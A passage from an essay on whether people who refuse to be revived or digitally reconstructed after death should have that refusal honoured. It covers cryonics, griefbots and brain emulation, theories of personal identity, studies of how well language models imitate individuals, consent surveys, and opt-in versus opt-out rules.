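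If revival is a gamble, it matters a great deal who decided to take it. Someone who signs up for cryonics has accepted the risk of being trapped for the sake of a longer life. But when a clinic revives a person who refused, it takes that gamble for her, and she bears the consequences if it goes badly.

Story's objection is strongest against signing up now, when nobody can know who will be running the clinic. Doctors who are about to wake someone know whether their society allows suicide, and may know how much damage the brain has suffered. But they can't vouch for whoever is in charge two hundred years later, when the revived person might still be alive. One commenter on the forum post *Cryonics companies should let people make conditions for reawakening* would sign up only if the company agreed never to revive him without guaranteeing his right to die. That condition is sensible, but a company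 could not keep the guarantee if a later government took the right away.

Story adds that living in the distant future would probably change a person's basic preferences, much as having a first child does. Someone from 400 BCE could not have judged whether life in the United States today would be good for them, even if it would be. This uncertainty makes it hard to be sure that revival would benefit anyone, but it also weakens refusals, since people who refuse revival know as little about the future as those who want it. Still, when neither side can tell whether a life would be good, it seems fairer to let the person who would live it decide.

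### Why the argument doesn't help griefbots

Starting a griefbot can't rescue anyone, because it doesn't bring the dead person back, and so deleting it doesn't return them to death. If the griefbot says it is glad to be back, it is producing the kind of sentence a glad person would write. The argument from reversibility fails for the same reason, because a chatbot's request to stay switched on isn't evidence that the dead person has changed their mind.

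Even enthusiasts for technological resurrection accept most of this. Turchin and Chernyakov class chatbots as a partial resurrection that reproduces behaviour but not inner states. They also warn that a selfish resurrector may care more about reproducing the dead person's behaviour than about whether the result is really her. They are thinking especially of lovers, who may settle for a quick, incomplete reconstruction to relieve their own loss.

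Turchin urges people to save as much data about themselves as possible, in case a future AI can use it to bring them back. A griefbot company that stores a dead man's messages might defend itself indirectly by claiming to preserve that chance. But this is at most a reason to keep the archive. Nobody needs to run a program that talks like him in the meantime, and sentences it invented could contaminate the record.

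Fedorov cared about the difference between an image of a person and the living person. He wanted every dead person back in the flesh, but he refused to sit for a portrait, so the painter Leonid Pasternak had to sketch him secretly in the library. Someone can wish to leave no image and still wish to live again. A detailed reconstruction or an emulated brain is harder to classify, because making one could be a rescue only if the result were the person who had died.

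## Whether the result would be the same person

Suppose a woman called Ruth writes "Do not bring me back" in her will and dies in 2030. Decades later, someone ignores the will and uses what remains of her to create something that talks like her and answers to her name. It might experience nothing, it might be a new conscious person who only resembles Ruth, or it might be Ruth, alive again. Which of these is true affects what her instruction means and who has grounds to complain.

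If an imitation of Ruth experiences nothing, she is still dead. Its maker may have wronged anyone it deceives or upsets and, if posthumous harm is possible, Ruth as she was when alive. The closest ordinary case is misuse of a likeness, such as forging letters in her handwriting. Spitale and Germani cite another writer's term for the worst version, "puppetry", in which a user makes the dead person say things she would never have agreed to say.

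Creating a new conscious being would also leave Ruth dead. If she wrote her instruction because one life was enough, then nobody has gone against it. She could still object that someone used her memories and character to make another person. This is most like creating a child from someone's stored sperm or eggs without permission. People who refuse to become genetic parents object to a person coming from them in that way, not to living twice. The maker could also wrong the new being by giving it a miserable life or letting it believe that it is Ruth.

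If Ruth herself is alive again, the closest case is treatment without consent, like Georgette Malette's transfusion. Ruth is the victim and can object in person. She can also change her mind, which nobody else can do for her. A griefbot or a new being that resembles her cannot release anyone from a promise they made to Ruth.

### Whether anyone would be there

In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) separates the question of whether the result would be conscious from the question of whether it would be Ruth. Her executor would need to know the answer to both. On consciousness, he describes two camps. Biological theorists think only living tissue can have experiences, so an emulation would have none. Functionalists think consciousness depends on the pattern of causes and effects in the brain, so a computer with the same pattern would be conscious too.

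Chalmers sides with the functionalists and argues from a case of gradual replacement. Suppose surgeons replace Ruth's neurons one at a time with devices that respond to every input exactly as the neurons did. Her behaviour never changes, and she still says she sees colours and feels pain. If she is no longer conscious by the end, her consciousness either vanished when a single neuron was replaced or faded while she sincerely insisted that nothing was different. Chalmers finds both hard to believe and concludes that she would remain conscious throughout.

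The argument assumes that a device could copy a neuron perfectly, and nobody knows whether one could. Even if the argument succeeds, it applies only to machines that copy the organisation of a brain. A griefbot copies some of what Ruth wrote, and its internal workings have nothing to do with hers. If the underlying language model had experiences, they would not be Ruth's. A rich reconstruction from records is harder to judge, because a program might match her behaviour closely while being organised differently inside.

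### What makes a later being the same person

Being exactly like someone isn't enough to be that person. Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. Chalmers would survive the twin's death, and the twin would be at most some consolation if Chalmers himself were killed. A theory of identity therefore has to say how a later being must be connected to Ruth, as well as how similar it must be.

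The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* divides the main answers into three groups. On bodily views, Ruth is whichever later being has her body, or is the same living organism. On psychological views, she is whichever later being has inherited her memories, beliefs and preferences. Most philosophers writing on the subject since the early twentieth century have held some version of the psychological view. Anticriterialists deny that any informative rule determines which later being is Ruth. Some philosophers try to combine bodily and psychological views.

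A stranger who by coincidence had all Ruth's memories would not have inherited them from her. An emulation would have, since each part of it comes from a scan of the part of her brain it models. A reconstruction from letters would also get its contents from Ruth, but much less directly, as a good biographer's knowledge of her does. Philosophers who require the normal cause of memory, a brain that keeps working, would reject both the emulation and the reconstruction. Those who accept any reliable cause could accept the emulation, and perhaps an extremely good reconstruction.

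Chalmers would like to be reconstructed from records if that ever becomes possible, and wonders how to make sure that future people do it. He plans to write about the future of artificial intelligence, presumably to interest them in reconstructing him. Ruth does not want to be reconstructed, so if Chalmers is right to hope that records could bring him back, she has reason to worry about hers.

Bodily and psychological views can both most easily count Ruth as the same person if her brain is thawed and repaired, because the brain is physically hers and holds her memories. Many cryonics customers store only a head, though, which is a problem for philosophers who think that people are organisms. If a clinic grew a new body for Ruth's head, these philosophers would disagree about whether the animal that woke up was the one that died. If the clinic scanned her brain instead, it would be doing what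 Chalmers calls destructive uploading. Chalmers thinks the delay would be the main difference from uploading a living brain.

### Two copies

In the 1950s the English philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a man, Charlie, who wakes up with what seem to be the memories of Guy Fawkes, all of them accurate. If this could make Charlie Fawkes, the same thing could happen to his brother and make him Fawkes too. They can't both be Fawkes, since they would then be one man, and neither has the better claim. Williams concluded that neither of them would be Fawkes, and that Charlie wouldn't be Fawkes even if he alone had the memories.

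Chalmers imagines that someone scans Dave without harming him and starts an emulation, DigiDave, on a computer. The biological man, BioDave, keeps Dave's house and friends, and most people would say that he is Dave and DigiDave is a copy. But then it is hard to see why destroying Dave's brain during the scan would have turned the copy into Dave. One reply is that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely connected to them, so DigiDave is Dave only if BioDave is gone. On this view, whether DigiDave is Dave can depend on what happens to BioDave in another room. On the other side, Chalmers offers the argument that Dave would survive if devices replaced his neurons over many years, and that speeding this up shouldn't kill him. He leans towards thinking that people could survive uploading, but would hesitate before trying it.

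In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit argued that identity is not what matters in survival. He imagined that surgeons put each half of his brain into a different body, and that both patients wake up with his memories and character. If only one operation had worked, he would have survived. But both worked, and he can't be both patients, because they are different people. Since there is also no reason to pick one, strictly he has ceased to exist. Parfit thought it would be absurd to regard this as being as bad as death, because the only difference is that a second operation succeeded. He concluded that what matters is that someone in the future is psychologically connected to you in the right way, which can be true to a greater or lesser degree.

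His conclusion makes a refusal like Ruth's much easier to interpret. Suppose a company emulates her brain, and the correct theory of identity implies that if there are two duplicates of Ruth, neither is her. The company could then run two emulations and claim that it hadn't revived her, but nobody would accept this defence. It makes more sense to interpret "I don't want to live again" as covering anything with most of what living again would have given her, whether or not the result is strictly Ruth.

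| | Bodily continuity | Psychological continuity | What matters, for Parfit | More than one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Griefbot | Not Ruth | Not Ruth | Almost nothing | Any number |
| Reconstruction from records | Not Ruth | Doubtful, and worse the more it guesses | Some, if it is conscious | Any number |
| Emulation of her brain | Not Ruth | Probably Ruth, if conscious and the only one | Nearly everything, if the scan is good | Any number |
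| Thawed and repaired brain | Probably Ruth | Ruth, if enough memory survived | Nearly everything, if the repair is good | Only if someone also scans it |

In *Transfer of Personality to a Synthetic Human*, Bamford and Danaher (2017) argue that identity is largely a social construction. Their example is the Dalai Lama, who continues from one body to the next because a community finds a child and treats him as the same person. On this account, Ruth's family would have some say over whether she has returned, and could partly honour her refusal by not calling the machine Ruth.

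### What the records leave out

Suppose a future AI has read every surviving record of Ruth and worked out most of what she was like, but 100 yes-or-no traits remain unknown, such as whether she regretted her first marriage. None of these traits gives any clue to the others, so each one doubles the number of different minds that fit the records. With 100, that number is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and at most one of these minds is Ruth's. A machine that made a billion of them every second would need about forty trillion years to make them all, and the records still would not show which one, if any, was hers.

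More intelligence does not help if the records contain no clue to a trait. They will usually contain some, but an AI that guessed each of 100 traits with 90 per cent accuracy would still get about ten wrong, and its chance of getting them all right would be 0.9¹⁰⁰, or roughly one in 38,000. At 99 per cent accuracy, it would still make at least one mistake nearly two times in three. Only new evidence, such as an unread diary, can reduce the number of minds that fit the evidence.

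If a stroke had erased Ruth's memory of her first marriage, she would have been the same woman with a gap in her memory. The reconstruction fills that gap with a confident feeling about the marriage that the AI made up, and neither the reconstruction nor anyone else could tell it from the feelings she really had. The same applies to an emulation or a repaired brain wherever damage has destroyed the original connections and a technician has had to guess. On a psychological view, then, the worse a brain is preserved, the closer reviving it comes to reconstruction.

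*Synthetic Personalities* (2026), a study of programs that imitate survey respondents, calls every such program "by design a lossy representation". This matters little in market research, where a realistic answer from roughly the right sort of person is enough.

### How well language models reproduce particular people

In a much-quoted 2024 experiment, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed about 1,000 people for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. The model reproduced their answers to a standard survey 85 per cent as accurately as the participants did themselves two weeks later. Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, points out that agreement on a questionnaire is only one kind of likeness to a particular person. Such likeness is a separate question from whether a program can pass for human, and from whether it is an individual with something of its own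 to lose.

A high score can mislead even as a measure of likeness. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested "digital twins" of 1,784 people, made by putting each person's answers to more than 500 questions about themselves into a model's prompt. The people and their twins then answered the questions from 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the twins scored 0.748. The same model scored 0.746 when given only facts such as age, sex and party, and 0.734 when given nothing about the person. Random answers scored 0.629. So nearly all of the twins' success came from patterns in how people in general answer. The correlation between people's answers and their twins', calculated separately for each question, averaged only 0.20.

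Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, also found in four datasets that predicting the average answer for everyone was more accurate than using the model. In one dataset, 2,058 participants answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart, which let Ahn and colleagues separate lasting differences between people from passing moods. Most of the lasting differences were specific to a question, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do but dislikes coriander. The model captured about a tenth of these question-specific differences, while people's own earlier answers captured 58 per cent. Training the model further on human answers made it worse at capturing them.

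Lost information explains only part of the failure. When Ahn and colleagues gave the same personal records to an ordinary statistical method, it explained two to three times as much of how people differed from the average as the language models did. The method had the advantage of seeing other participants' answers to the same questions, but its results show that the records held clues the language models missed. A model built to predict people's behaviour can do better. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes one called Chiron, trained on questionnaires, personal writing and experiments. The full collection, including material kept for testing, covers 288,307 personal records. Across 29 kinds of behaviour, Chiron predicted held-back answers with an accuracy of 0.504, compared with 0.393 to 0.418 for leading general-purpose models.

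Reconstructions may be least accurate for people who were unusual in life. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, had four older models read people's Facebook posts and then fill in a personality test as those people. The models did best with people near the middle of each scale and often gave middling answers for those at the ends. Giving the models more posts did not reliably improve the results. If Ruth was exceptionally shy or quarrelsome, a program like this would make the reconstructed Ruth more ordinary than she was.

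In conversation, however, an imitation can be hard to tell from the person it copies. For *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026), the lead author built an imitation of himself from 434,085 messages, collected from about ten years of conversations. Twenty friends and colleagues each chatted with him and the program together on a set topic, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper, and then guessed which was which. They picked the real man in 13 of 20 rounds, which is not clearly better than chance. In another ten rounds, the program competed against friends of his who were pretending to be him, and the judge preferred the program in seven. These are small numbers, and a ten-minute chat on a set topic is not a searching test. But the program ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024, and an imitation built on a current model would probably be harder to tell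 from him.

Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Turing Test*, ran a stricter test with a much smaller model and ten years of messages from another volunteer. Seven people who had known him for at least three years ranked his real replies against imitations, and put the real ones first most often. Five strangers, given only a short profile of him, tended to prefer an imitation.

A program can already sound like a person while being a poor guide to what that person would have said on a new subject. This is worrying for someone like Ruth, because the people who can tell the difference are those who knew her. Once they have all died, nobody will be left to notice that the Ruth in the archive expresses opinions the real Ruth would have found ridiculous.

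None of these experiments measures identity. A program that predicted every answer Ruth would have given might still be only a very good copy of her, and Ruth herself, revived with some brain damage, would do badly on the same test.

### If someone has already made it

If the reconstruction of Ruth is a griefbot, whoever runs it can honour her refusal by deleting it, and usually should. If it is a new conscious being, deleting it means killing someone. Ruth's refusal gave her authority over her own life and what others made from her remains, but not over the life of a person who did not exist when she wrote it.

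The comparison with children is helpful. In 1995 British doctors took sperm from Stephen Blood, who was dying in a coma, at the request of his wife, Diane. Stephen had not given the written consent the law required. After a court case, Diane had treatment in Belgium and later gave birth to two sons. People still disagree about whether the doctors should have taken the sperm, but few would say the boys had any less right to live. Chalmers similarly grants that even DigiDave, the copy, "presumably has some rights".

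The new being would need more than permission to keep running. Its maker should tell it where it came from and that Ruth had refused, which would be dreadful news for someone who remembers writing the refusal. It should be free to take another name and stop playing Ruth for the family. It would also know things Ruth had told nobody, and her refusal could still be a reason to keep those private, since it can live perfectly well without publishing them. What the family owes it is much less clear. They may honour Ruth by refusing to treat it as her, but it will remember bringing up her children and may love them.

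If the being is Ruth, her present decision should prevail. If she wants to live, she has changed her mind. Even Dworkin could agree to follow her present decision, because a healthy Ruth could judge her life as a whole, unlike Margo, who had dementia.

Parfit imagined a young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman who will inherit land and wants to give it to the peasants. Fearing that he will lose his ideals, he signs a document that will give the land away and that only his wife can cancel. He makes her promise never to cancel it, even if he asks, and in middle age he does ask. Parfit thought she might reasonably feel that only the young man could release her from the promise, and that he was gone. A friend who had promised to keep Ruth dead might feel the same about a cheerful woman whom a clinic had repaired and modernised. But the friend would have to end the life of someone who was asking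 to live, while the wife would only have to leave a document alone.

In practice nobody may know which of the three they are dealing with. Chalmers notes that there is no "consciousness meter", and what the machine says about itself can't settle the matter. The chance that deleting a present-day griefbot would kill Ruth or a copy of her is small enough to ignore. For a whole-brain emulation the chance is too large to ignore, so it is probably better to pause the program and keep the file while people investigate. This treats Ruth poorly, since she asked not to be stored, but unlike deletion it can be undone.

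An obvious objection is that this rewards whoever ignored the refusal. A man who wanted Ruth back could start the emulation in secret and then argue that it had a right to live. A court could fine him and take the emulation out of his control, so that he gained neither company nor money from it, but neither measure would give Ruth what she had asked for, because honouring her refusal would have meant stopping him before he switched the emulation on.

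## What people say they want, and whether they keep to it

Whoever holds a dead person's records or stored brain is best placed to stop others from bringing that person back. If the dead person left no instructions, the holder has to guess what she wanted, and surveys help a little with that. If she refused forty years ago, the holder may wonder whether she would still refuse. There is hardly any direct research on whether refusals of reconstruction last, so people who argue about it have to rely on evidence from medicine, where patients sometimes receive treatment they have refused.

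### The Catherine experiment

In August 2023 Masaki Iwasaki, a legal scholar now at Seoul National University, gave 222 American adults a short story to read online. Catherine, a woman in her twenties, dies in a car crash. Her grieving friends see an advertisement for a service that would use the texts, recordings and images she left to recreate her as a "virtual android" that would look and think like her. They don't know what she would have thought. Of the participants, 77 per cent found it socially unacceptable for the friends to go ahead, and 11 per cent found it acceptable.

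Iwasaki then added that Catherine's parents had agreed. Acceptance rose to 27 per cent, but 57 per cent still objected. When participants next imagined themselves as Catherine, 59 per cent opposed their own reconstruction and 28 per cent agreed to it. When they imagined themselves as her parents, without knowing her wishes, only 17 per cent would have agreed, so people were apparently more protective of a child than of themselves.

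Finally, Iwasaki divided the participants at random and told 114 of them that Catherine had said while alive that she agreed to being recreated. He told the other 108 that she had said she disagreed. In the first group, 58 per cent now found the plan acceptable, compared with three people (3 per cent) in the second. He told De Gruyter's *Resurrection Consent* (2024) that he had expected a difference but was surprised by its size.

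A quarter of the participants who knew that Catherine had agreed to the plan still called it unacceptable. De Gruyter puts the figure at around 40 per cent, which seems to include people who were neutral. Her wishes also made less difference to the participants who had liked the plan from the start. That could be important because people who like the idea are the most likely to build a griefbot, but only 25 participants were in this group.

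Catherine's refusal seems to have changed fewer minds than the headline figures suggest. Before participants knew what she wanted, 77 per cent objected, and learning that she had refused raised that share only to 89 per cent. Most people treated her silence almost as if it were a refusal, while her consent made a big difference.

That comparison is less reliable than the one between the two random groups, because the wording changed. The earlier question mentioned "major concerns such as ethics and privacy", and the last one did not. Iwasaki also didn't have the money for a control group that wasn't told Catherine's wishes, so he couldn't measure the separate effects of her saying yes and saying no. He used only one story, and several of its details probably encouraged people to object. Her friends wanted the android, not her family, and participants might have sympathised more with a widower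 with small children. An android also sounds stranger than a chatbot. The gap between 58 and 3 per cent is so large that a better experiment would probably still find one, but with a different story, the share who opposed their own reconstruction might easily be 45 or 70 per cent instead of 59.

### Surveys elsewhere

Most of the other surveys come from companies. The production company Whatever, which had recreated a Japanese comedian's dead mother for television, surveyed 1,000 people in the United States and Japan. Immerse's *Guidelines for ethical virtual resurrection of the “working dead”* reports that two-thirds would not want anyone to resurrect them digitally, and three-quarters would not do it to someone else. People objected more as the likeness became more realistic, least to text and most to video. The company had no obvious reason to want these results, since it was in the business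 of making such likenesses.

The estate-planning company Willful found that 75 per cent of people in Canada did not want their partner turned into a chatbot, CTV News reported in July 2026. In Ontario the figure was 76 per cent, and only 6 per cent wanted to keep chatting with a digital version of a loved one, according to Now Toronto's *Would you talk to an AI version of a loved one*. Neither article gives the number of people surveyed. The question was also about talking to a dead partner, and someone might dread that without minding what happens to their own messages.

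Surveys by other companies have found much more enthusiasm. The marketing agency VML surveyed 31,500 consumers in 20 countries, and 45 per cent were interested in uploading their personalities so that AI could bring them back as an avatar, RetailWire reports. In a survey of 3,000 people by the company EduBrain, a third of millennials and a quarter of Generation Z wanted to preserve themselves with AI, compared with a tenth of Generation X, according to TechRadar.

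A British survey by YouGov found that only one in ten people under 65 wanted to become a chatbot (TechSPARK, 2018). The higher figures in later surveys do not show that people are warming to the idea, because the surveys asked different people different questions. People can say they are "interested" without committing to anything, and VML asked about avatars alongside virtual dinner parties. Iwasaki asked people whether they would let their friends do it. The wording could account for much of the gap between his 28 per cent and VML's 45.

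The EduBrain figures suggest that quarrels will arise between children and their parents. A tenth of Generation X wanted to be preserved, but 27 per cent of Generation Z, many of whom have Generation X parents, said they would want to immortalise their relatives. Surveys of the general public may also understate the demand. CTV News notes that people in mourning are more likely than others to consider using AI tools, and they will also have the dead person's messages.

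None of these surveys covered living again. Mou, Lan and Lu (2025) came closer in *Emerging Media Use and Acceptance of Digital Immortality*. In 2023 they asked 462 Chinese adults, mostly in their twenties, to imagine several futures and say how they felt about each. Sixty-seven per cent of the feelings about a future in which people pursue a body that lasts for ever were negative. For a future in which the body dies but the person's consciousness goes on online, 39 per cent were negative, 28 per cent positive and the rest neutral or unsure. One participant wondered whether somebody could steal or control an online consciousness, while another looked forward to closer ties between generations.

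These answers show that people who are repelled by one way of continuing to exist may be fairly comfortable with another. We can't use them to estimate how many people would refuse cryonics, because having a body that never dies is different from being frozen and revived.

### Opt-in and opt-out

Both opt-in and opt-out rules protect someone who clearly refused, at least in principle. The choice between them matters for people who said nothing. Harbinja, Edwards and McVey's "do not bot me" clause is an opt-out, since it helps only those who write it. Iwasaki tentatively prefers an opt-in rule and supports it with a small economic model.

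In the model, each person expects to gain or lose some amount *b* from their own reconstruction. Survivors gain *f* on average from each reconstruction, and putting a wish on record costs *e* in time, money or unpleasantness. Under an opt-in rule, people bother to say yes only if *b* is greater than *e*. Under an opt-out rule, they bother to say no only if *b* is less than −*e*. Everyone in between stays silent whichever rule is in force, so the rule decides for them. The advantage of opt-in over opt-out is then

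*e* × (number who would opt out − number who would opt in) − (total of *b* + *f* for everyone in between)

In an invented example, 40 of 100 people would hate to be reconstructed (−10 points each), 20 would mildly dislike it (−1), 20 would mildly like it (+1) and 20 would love it (+10). Recording a wish subtracts 2 points.

| | Opt-in rule | Opt-out rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who speaks up | The 20 who would love it | The 40 who would hate it |
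| Cost of speaking up | 40 | 80 |
| People reconstructed | 20 | 60, including 20 who mildly dislike it |
| Total, if survivors gain nothing | 160 | 120 |
| Total, if survivors gain 3 points each time | 220 | 300 |

If only the interests of the people who might be reconstructed count, an opt-in rule is better, because fewer people have to state their wishes. If survivors' interests count too, opt-in is better only when survivors gain less than 1 point from each reconstruction. At 3 points, an opt-out rule is much better. So a majority against reconstruction isn't enough to justify an opt-in rule. The choice also depends on how much survivors gain, which Iwasaki didn't measure.

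He replies, first, that survivors who respect a dead person's wishes would take little pleasure in overriding them, and second, that survivors who would gain a great deal could persuade or even pay the person to consent beforehand. The first reply is convincing for people who would hate the idea, but the opt-out rule already lets them refuse. It is much less convincing for the 40 in the middle, who hardly mind either way. The second reply works only for families who discuss the matter before anyone dies.

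The model also assumes that everyone with a strong view acts on it, which is too hopeful. A representative German survey, Bitkom's *Digitales Erbe* (2025), found that 60 per cent wanted their digital content hidden from others after their death, but only 32 per cent of internet users had made even partial arrangements for it. In Israel, Tal Morse and Michael Birnhack found in 2017 that 6 per cent of internet users had switched on the tools that Google and Facebook offer for this purpose. Suppose that half of the people with strong views in the example never record them. Leaving survivors aside, the opt-in total falls to 80 and the opt-out total to −40. Unrecorded wishes lower the total more under the opt-out rule because twice as many people would hate to be reconstructed as would love it.

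Defaults can also change what people want. In a 2003 experiment on organ donation, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein found that 42 per cent of people agreed to be donors when they had to opt in, and 82 per cent when they had to opt out. If leaving a griefbot behind became normal, some people who now recoil from griefbots would probably stop minding. Iwasaki acknowledges this, though his model treats preferences as fixed.

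A more basic objection is that the model adds everyone's gains and losses together. If survivors gained enough, reconstructing people who had explicitly refused would count as the better choice under the model, and Iwasaki avoids this result only by limiting the comparison to the two rules. Anyone who thinks a refusal is binding will reject this way of deciding. An opt-out rule also treats everyone who died before griefbots existed as having agreed, though they had no chance to object.

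An opt-in rule seems right for companies and for anything public, since the people in the middle lose little under it and it protects those who never got round to objecting. For a private griefbot that a widow makes from her own memories, the model gives less reason to presume against her. The choice of rule matters less if recording a wish is easy, because the group in the middle shrinks as *e* does. If recording a wish took no effort and everyone did it, the two rules would have the same result. An easy-to-use, well-known register might therefore do more good than winning the argument about defaults.

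### Whether a refusal lasts

Belanger (2025) notes in *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live* that doctors have long known that patients change their minds about end-of-life treatment, sometimes within days. The usual estimate of how often comes from a 2014 review by Catherine Auriemma and colleagues. In 17 of the 24 studies with usable figures, more than 70 per cent of preferences stayed the same when researchers asked again. Preferences were more stable among people who were seriously ill and people who had already planned their care. Refusals of treatment were generally more stable than requests for it.

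Stefanie Sharman, Elizabeth Loftus and colleagues asked older Americans which treatments they would want if they became gravely ill, and asked again a year later. Roughly a quarter of the choices had changed. In about three-quarters of those cases, people wrongly remembered having held their new view all along. Someone whose written refusal is out of date may therefore never think to update it, because she believes it already matches her current view.

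Being close to death changes minds too. In a British study from 1990, Maurice Slevin and colleagues asked people whether they would accept a gruelling course of chemotherapy in return for three more months of life. About 10 per cent of healthy people said yes, compared with 42 per cent of cancer patients. Healthy people who refuse more life may not yet be able to feel how much they would value it if they were dying.

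These findings give some reason to doubt a refusal that a healthy woman wrote at thirty and never mentioned again before dying at eighty-five, but they are a poor guide to someone who died settled in her view. Patients change their minds because they keep having new experiences. They get worse or better, find that a ventilator is more bearable than they feared, or meet a grandchild. A woman who repeated her refusal in her last month did so after going through all of that. After her death, she has no new experiences that could change her mind unless somebody revives her.

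The questions also differ in how much they depend on people predicting their own feelings. A directive about ventilators is partly a prediction about how much discomfort one could stand, and such predictions are often wrong. Someone who refuses a griefbot to protect her privacy isn't predicting how she will feel, because she won't be there to feel it. A religious objection to disturbing the dead doesn't depend on such a prediction either. The medical evidence is therefore most relevant to someone who refused revival because she expected to be miserable in the future.

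Researchers could learn more about this quite cheaply by asking the same people about reconstruction every few years, and again after a bereavement or a serious diagnosis. None of the surveys above did so.

### People who were brought back anyway

The rescue argument depends heavily on the chance that someone who refused would be glad afterwards. The nearest medical evidence comes from patients resuscitated after their hearts stopped. At a Boston hospital in the early 1980s, Susanna Bedell and Thomas Delbanco interviewed 24 survivors who were able to discuss their resuscitation. Eight said firmly that they had not wanted it and would not want it in future.

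Eight people are too few to support a percentage, but enough to refute the idea that everyone is grateful once awake. Few of the patients had discussed the question with their doctors beforehand, so the study relied on what they later said their earlier wishes had been. Emily Moin, an intensive care doctor whom Belanger interviewed, distrusts that method, and Sharman's results suggest she is right to. Moin also says that some patients change their preferences after life-saving treatment because they now know what to expect. The interviews probably overstate how often past and present wishes agree. People who came to accept resuscitation may have forgotten that they once opposed it, in which case the interviews would miss the people the rescue argument relies on.

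Better evidence for the rescuers comes from people living in conditions that many healthy people believe they could not bear. In 2011 Marie-Aurélie Bruno and colleagues published a survey of patients with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralysed. Of the 65 who answered, 47 said they were happy and 18 said they were unhappy. Many others never replied, and they may have been worse off. Still, people seem to be bad at predicting how well they would adapt, and someone who refuses revival because she can't imagine being happy among strangers may be making the same mistake. But most of the patients who adapted had families and carers they knew, and a person revived after two centuries would not.

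Some people cite survivors of suicide attempts as proof that those who choose death would be glad of rescue. David Owens and colleagues reviewed 90 follow-up studies of people who had harmed themselves. About 2 per cent died by suicide within a year, and around 7 per cent did in the studies that lasted longer than nine years. More than nine in ten did not die by suicide, and that is a very good reason to intervene in a crisis and offer help afterwards.

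However, people who survive a suicide attempt and don't later die by suicide aren't necessarily glad they survived. Gregg Henriques and colleagues asked several hundred people soon after an attempt how they felt about having survived. Roughly a third were glad, about a fifth wished they had died, and the largest group had mixed feelings. Feelings often improve with time and treatment, so these early answers probably understate how many were eventually glad.

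The case for overriding a suicidal person's wish does not apply to an ordinary refusal of revival. A suicidal crisis usually passes, and it often comes with an illness or distress that other people can relieve. Helpers override the wish partly because they doubt that it is the person's settled view. A woman who enjoyed her life, died of old age and wanted no second one was never in such a crisis, and she did not choose death over life, since she was going to die anyway. But if she had written her refusal during a severe depression and later recovered, her executor would have good reason to look for what she said once she was well.

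Only the survivors can be glad or sorry about a griefbot afterwards, and they too can misjudge beforehand how they will feel. CTV News reported on Rebecca Nolan, whose father died when she was 14. Fifteen years later, partly for a radio documentary, she trained a bot on recordings he had left. It sounded exactly like him, but it described a camping trip that she was sure had never happened, and she argued with it. She talked to it once, for about two hours, and never again. She used to talk to her father in her head, and now, she says, he "lives inside of a computer".

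Nolan wishes she had never made the griefbot. Her reaction may not be typical, but families who want to override a refusal usually argue that a griefbot would comfort them, and her case suggests they may be no better at predicting this than the dead person was at predicting the future.

### Letting a program guess

The dead cannot be asked what they want, but a program might predict their answer. Doctors face a similar problem with unconscious patients. Georg Starke, of the Technical University of Munich, and his colleagues used survey answers from Swiss people over fifty to build three models that predict whether someone would want resuscitation after a cardiac arrest. Belanger reports that the models were right up to 70 per cent of the time and did better on average than human surrogates. When David Shalowitz and colleagues pooled the research in 2006, they found that relatives and other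 surrogates had predicted patients' wishes correctly only 68 per cent of the time.

Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad, a researcher at a hospital in Seattle, hopes to predict what patients would want with about two-thirds accuracy, using models that draw on their medical records. As of October 2025, he had not tried the models with any patient, and no hospital was using such a system. He can check a prediction only if the patient recovers and says what she would have wanted. Moin objects that hospitals would most want to use the models for patients who can't speak and have no one to speak for them, and that nobody can ever check those predictions. Predictions about the dead can't be checked either, so a model might do well on living people and fail badly on the dead without anyone finding out.

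An accuracy of 70 per cent is also less impressive than it sounds. If 59 per cent of people oppose their own reconstruction, a program that answered "no" for everyone would be right 59 per cent of the time. Newer models with more personal data will probably do better than Starke's. But if people change their own answers when asked again a year later, that limits how accurate any program can be.

To compare a prediction with a written refusal, suppose that 1,000 people refused reconstruction and 50 of them later changed their minds without telling anyone. A program that correctly predicts each person's final view 70 per cent of the time would identify 35 of those 50, but it would also wrongly report a change of mind in 285 of the other 950. Only about one in nine of the 320 people it picked out would really have changed their mind. The program would need to be right 95 per cent of the time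 before its reports of a change were as likely to be true as false.

The result depends on how many people change their minds. If 300 of the 1,000 had done so, which is a plausible rate given some of the studies of directives, even the program with 70 per cent accuracy would be right about half the people it picked out. With 90 per cent accuracy, it would be right about four-fifths of them. A program could therefore be accurate enough that it would be unreasonable to bet against its predictions.

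Even then, its prediction shouldn't outweigh a clear refusal, because a refusal is a decision and a prediction is only evidence of what someone might have decided. A shopkeeper who is 95 per cent sure that a customer would like a coat still can't charge her for it. Starke makes a related point that his own models may succeed by matching patterns in age or sex, and so do not "necessarily reflect an autonomous choice". People who think a refusal matters only as evidence of how the person would feel on waking should be more open to a prediction, at least in the case of true revival. But they should also consider how bad it would be to wake someone who never wanted to wake.

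Predicting a person's wishes is more useful when they said nothing, or wrote only something vague about holograms. It might help a family notice that their mother disliked attention all her life. One doctor Belanger spoke to suggested that AI could be a "launchpad" for family conversations like this, though he doubted that anyone needs AI to ask who a person was and what she enjoyed.

In 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues proposed training a language model on a patient's own emails, posts and medical records to estimate her preferences about treatment. Such a model is close to a griefbot, a chatbot that imitates a dead person. A participant in *Exploring public perceptions of artificial intelligence in bereavement support*, a qualitative study of griefbots, feared that AI might not represent a dead person's "free will". And if a patient had objected to anyone feeding her private letters to a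 machine, training a model on them after her death to estimate her wishes would violate that objection. A cruder model that used only her age, sex and religion would avoid this problem, but it could estimate only what people like her tend to want.

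## What the law does with a refusal about data, voice and likeness

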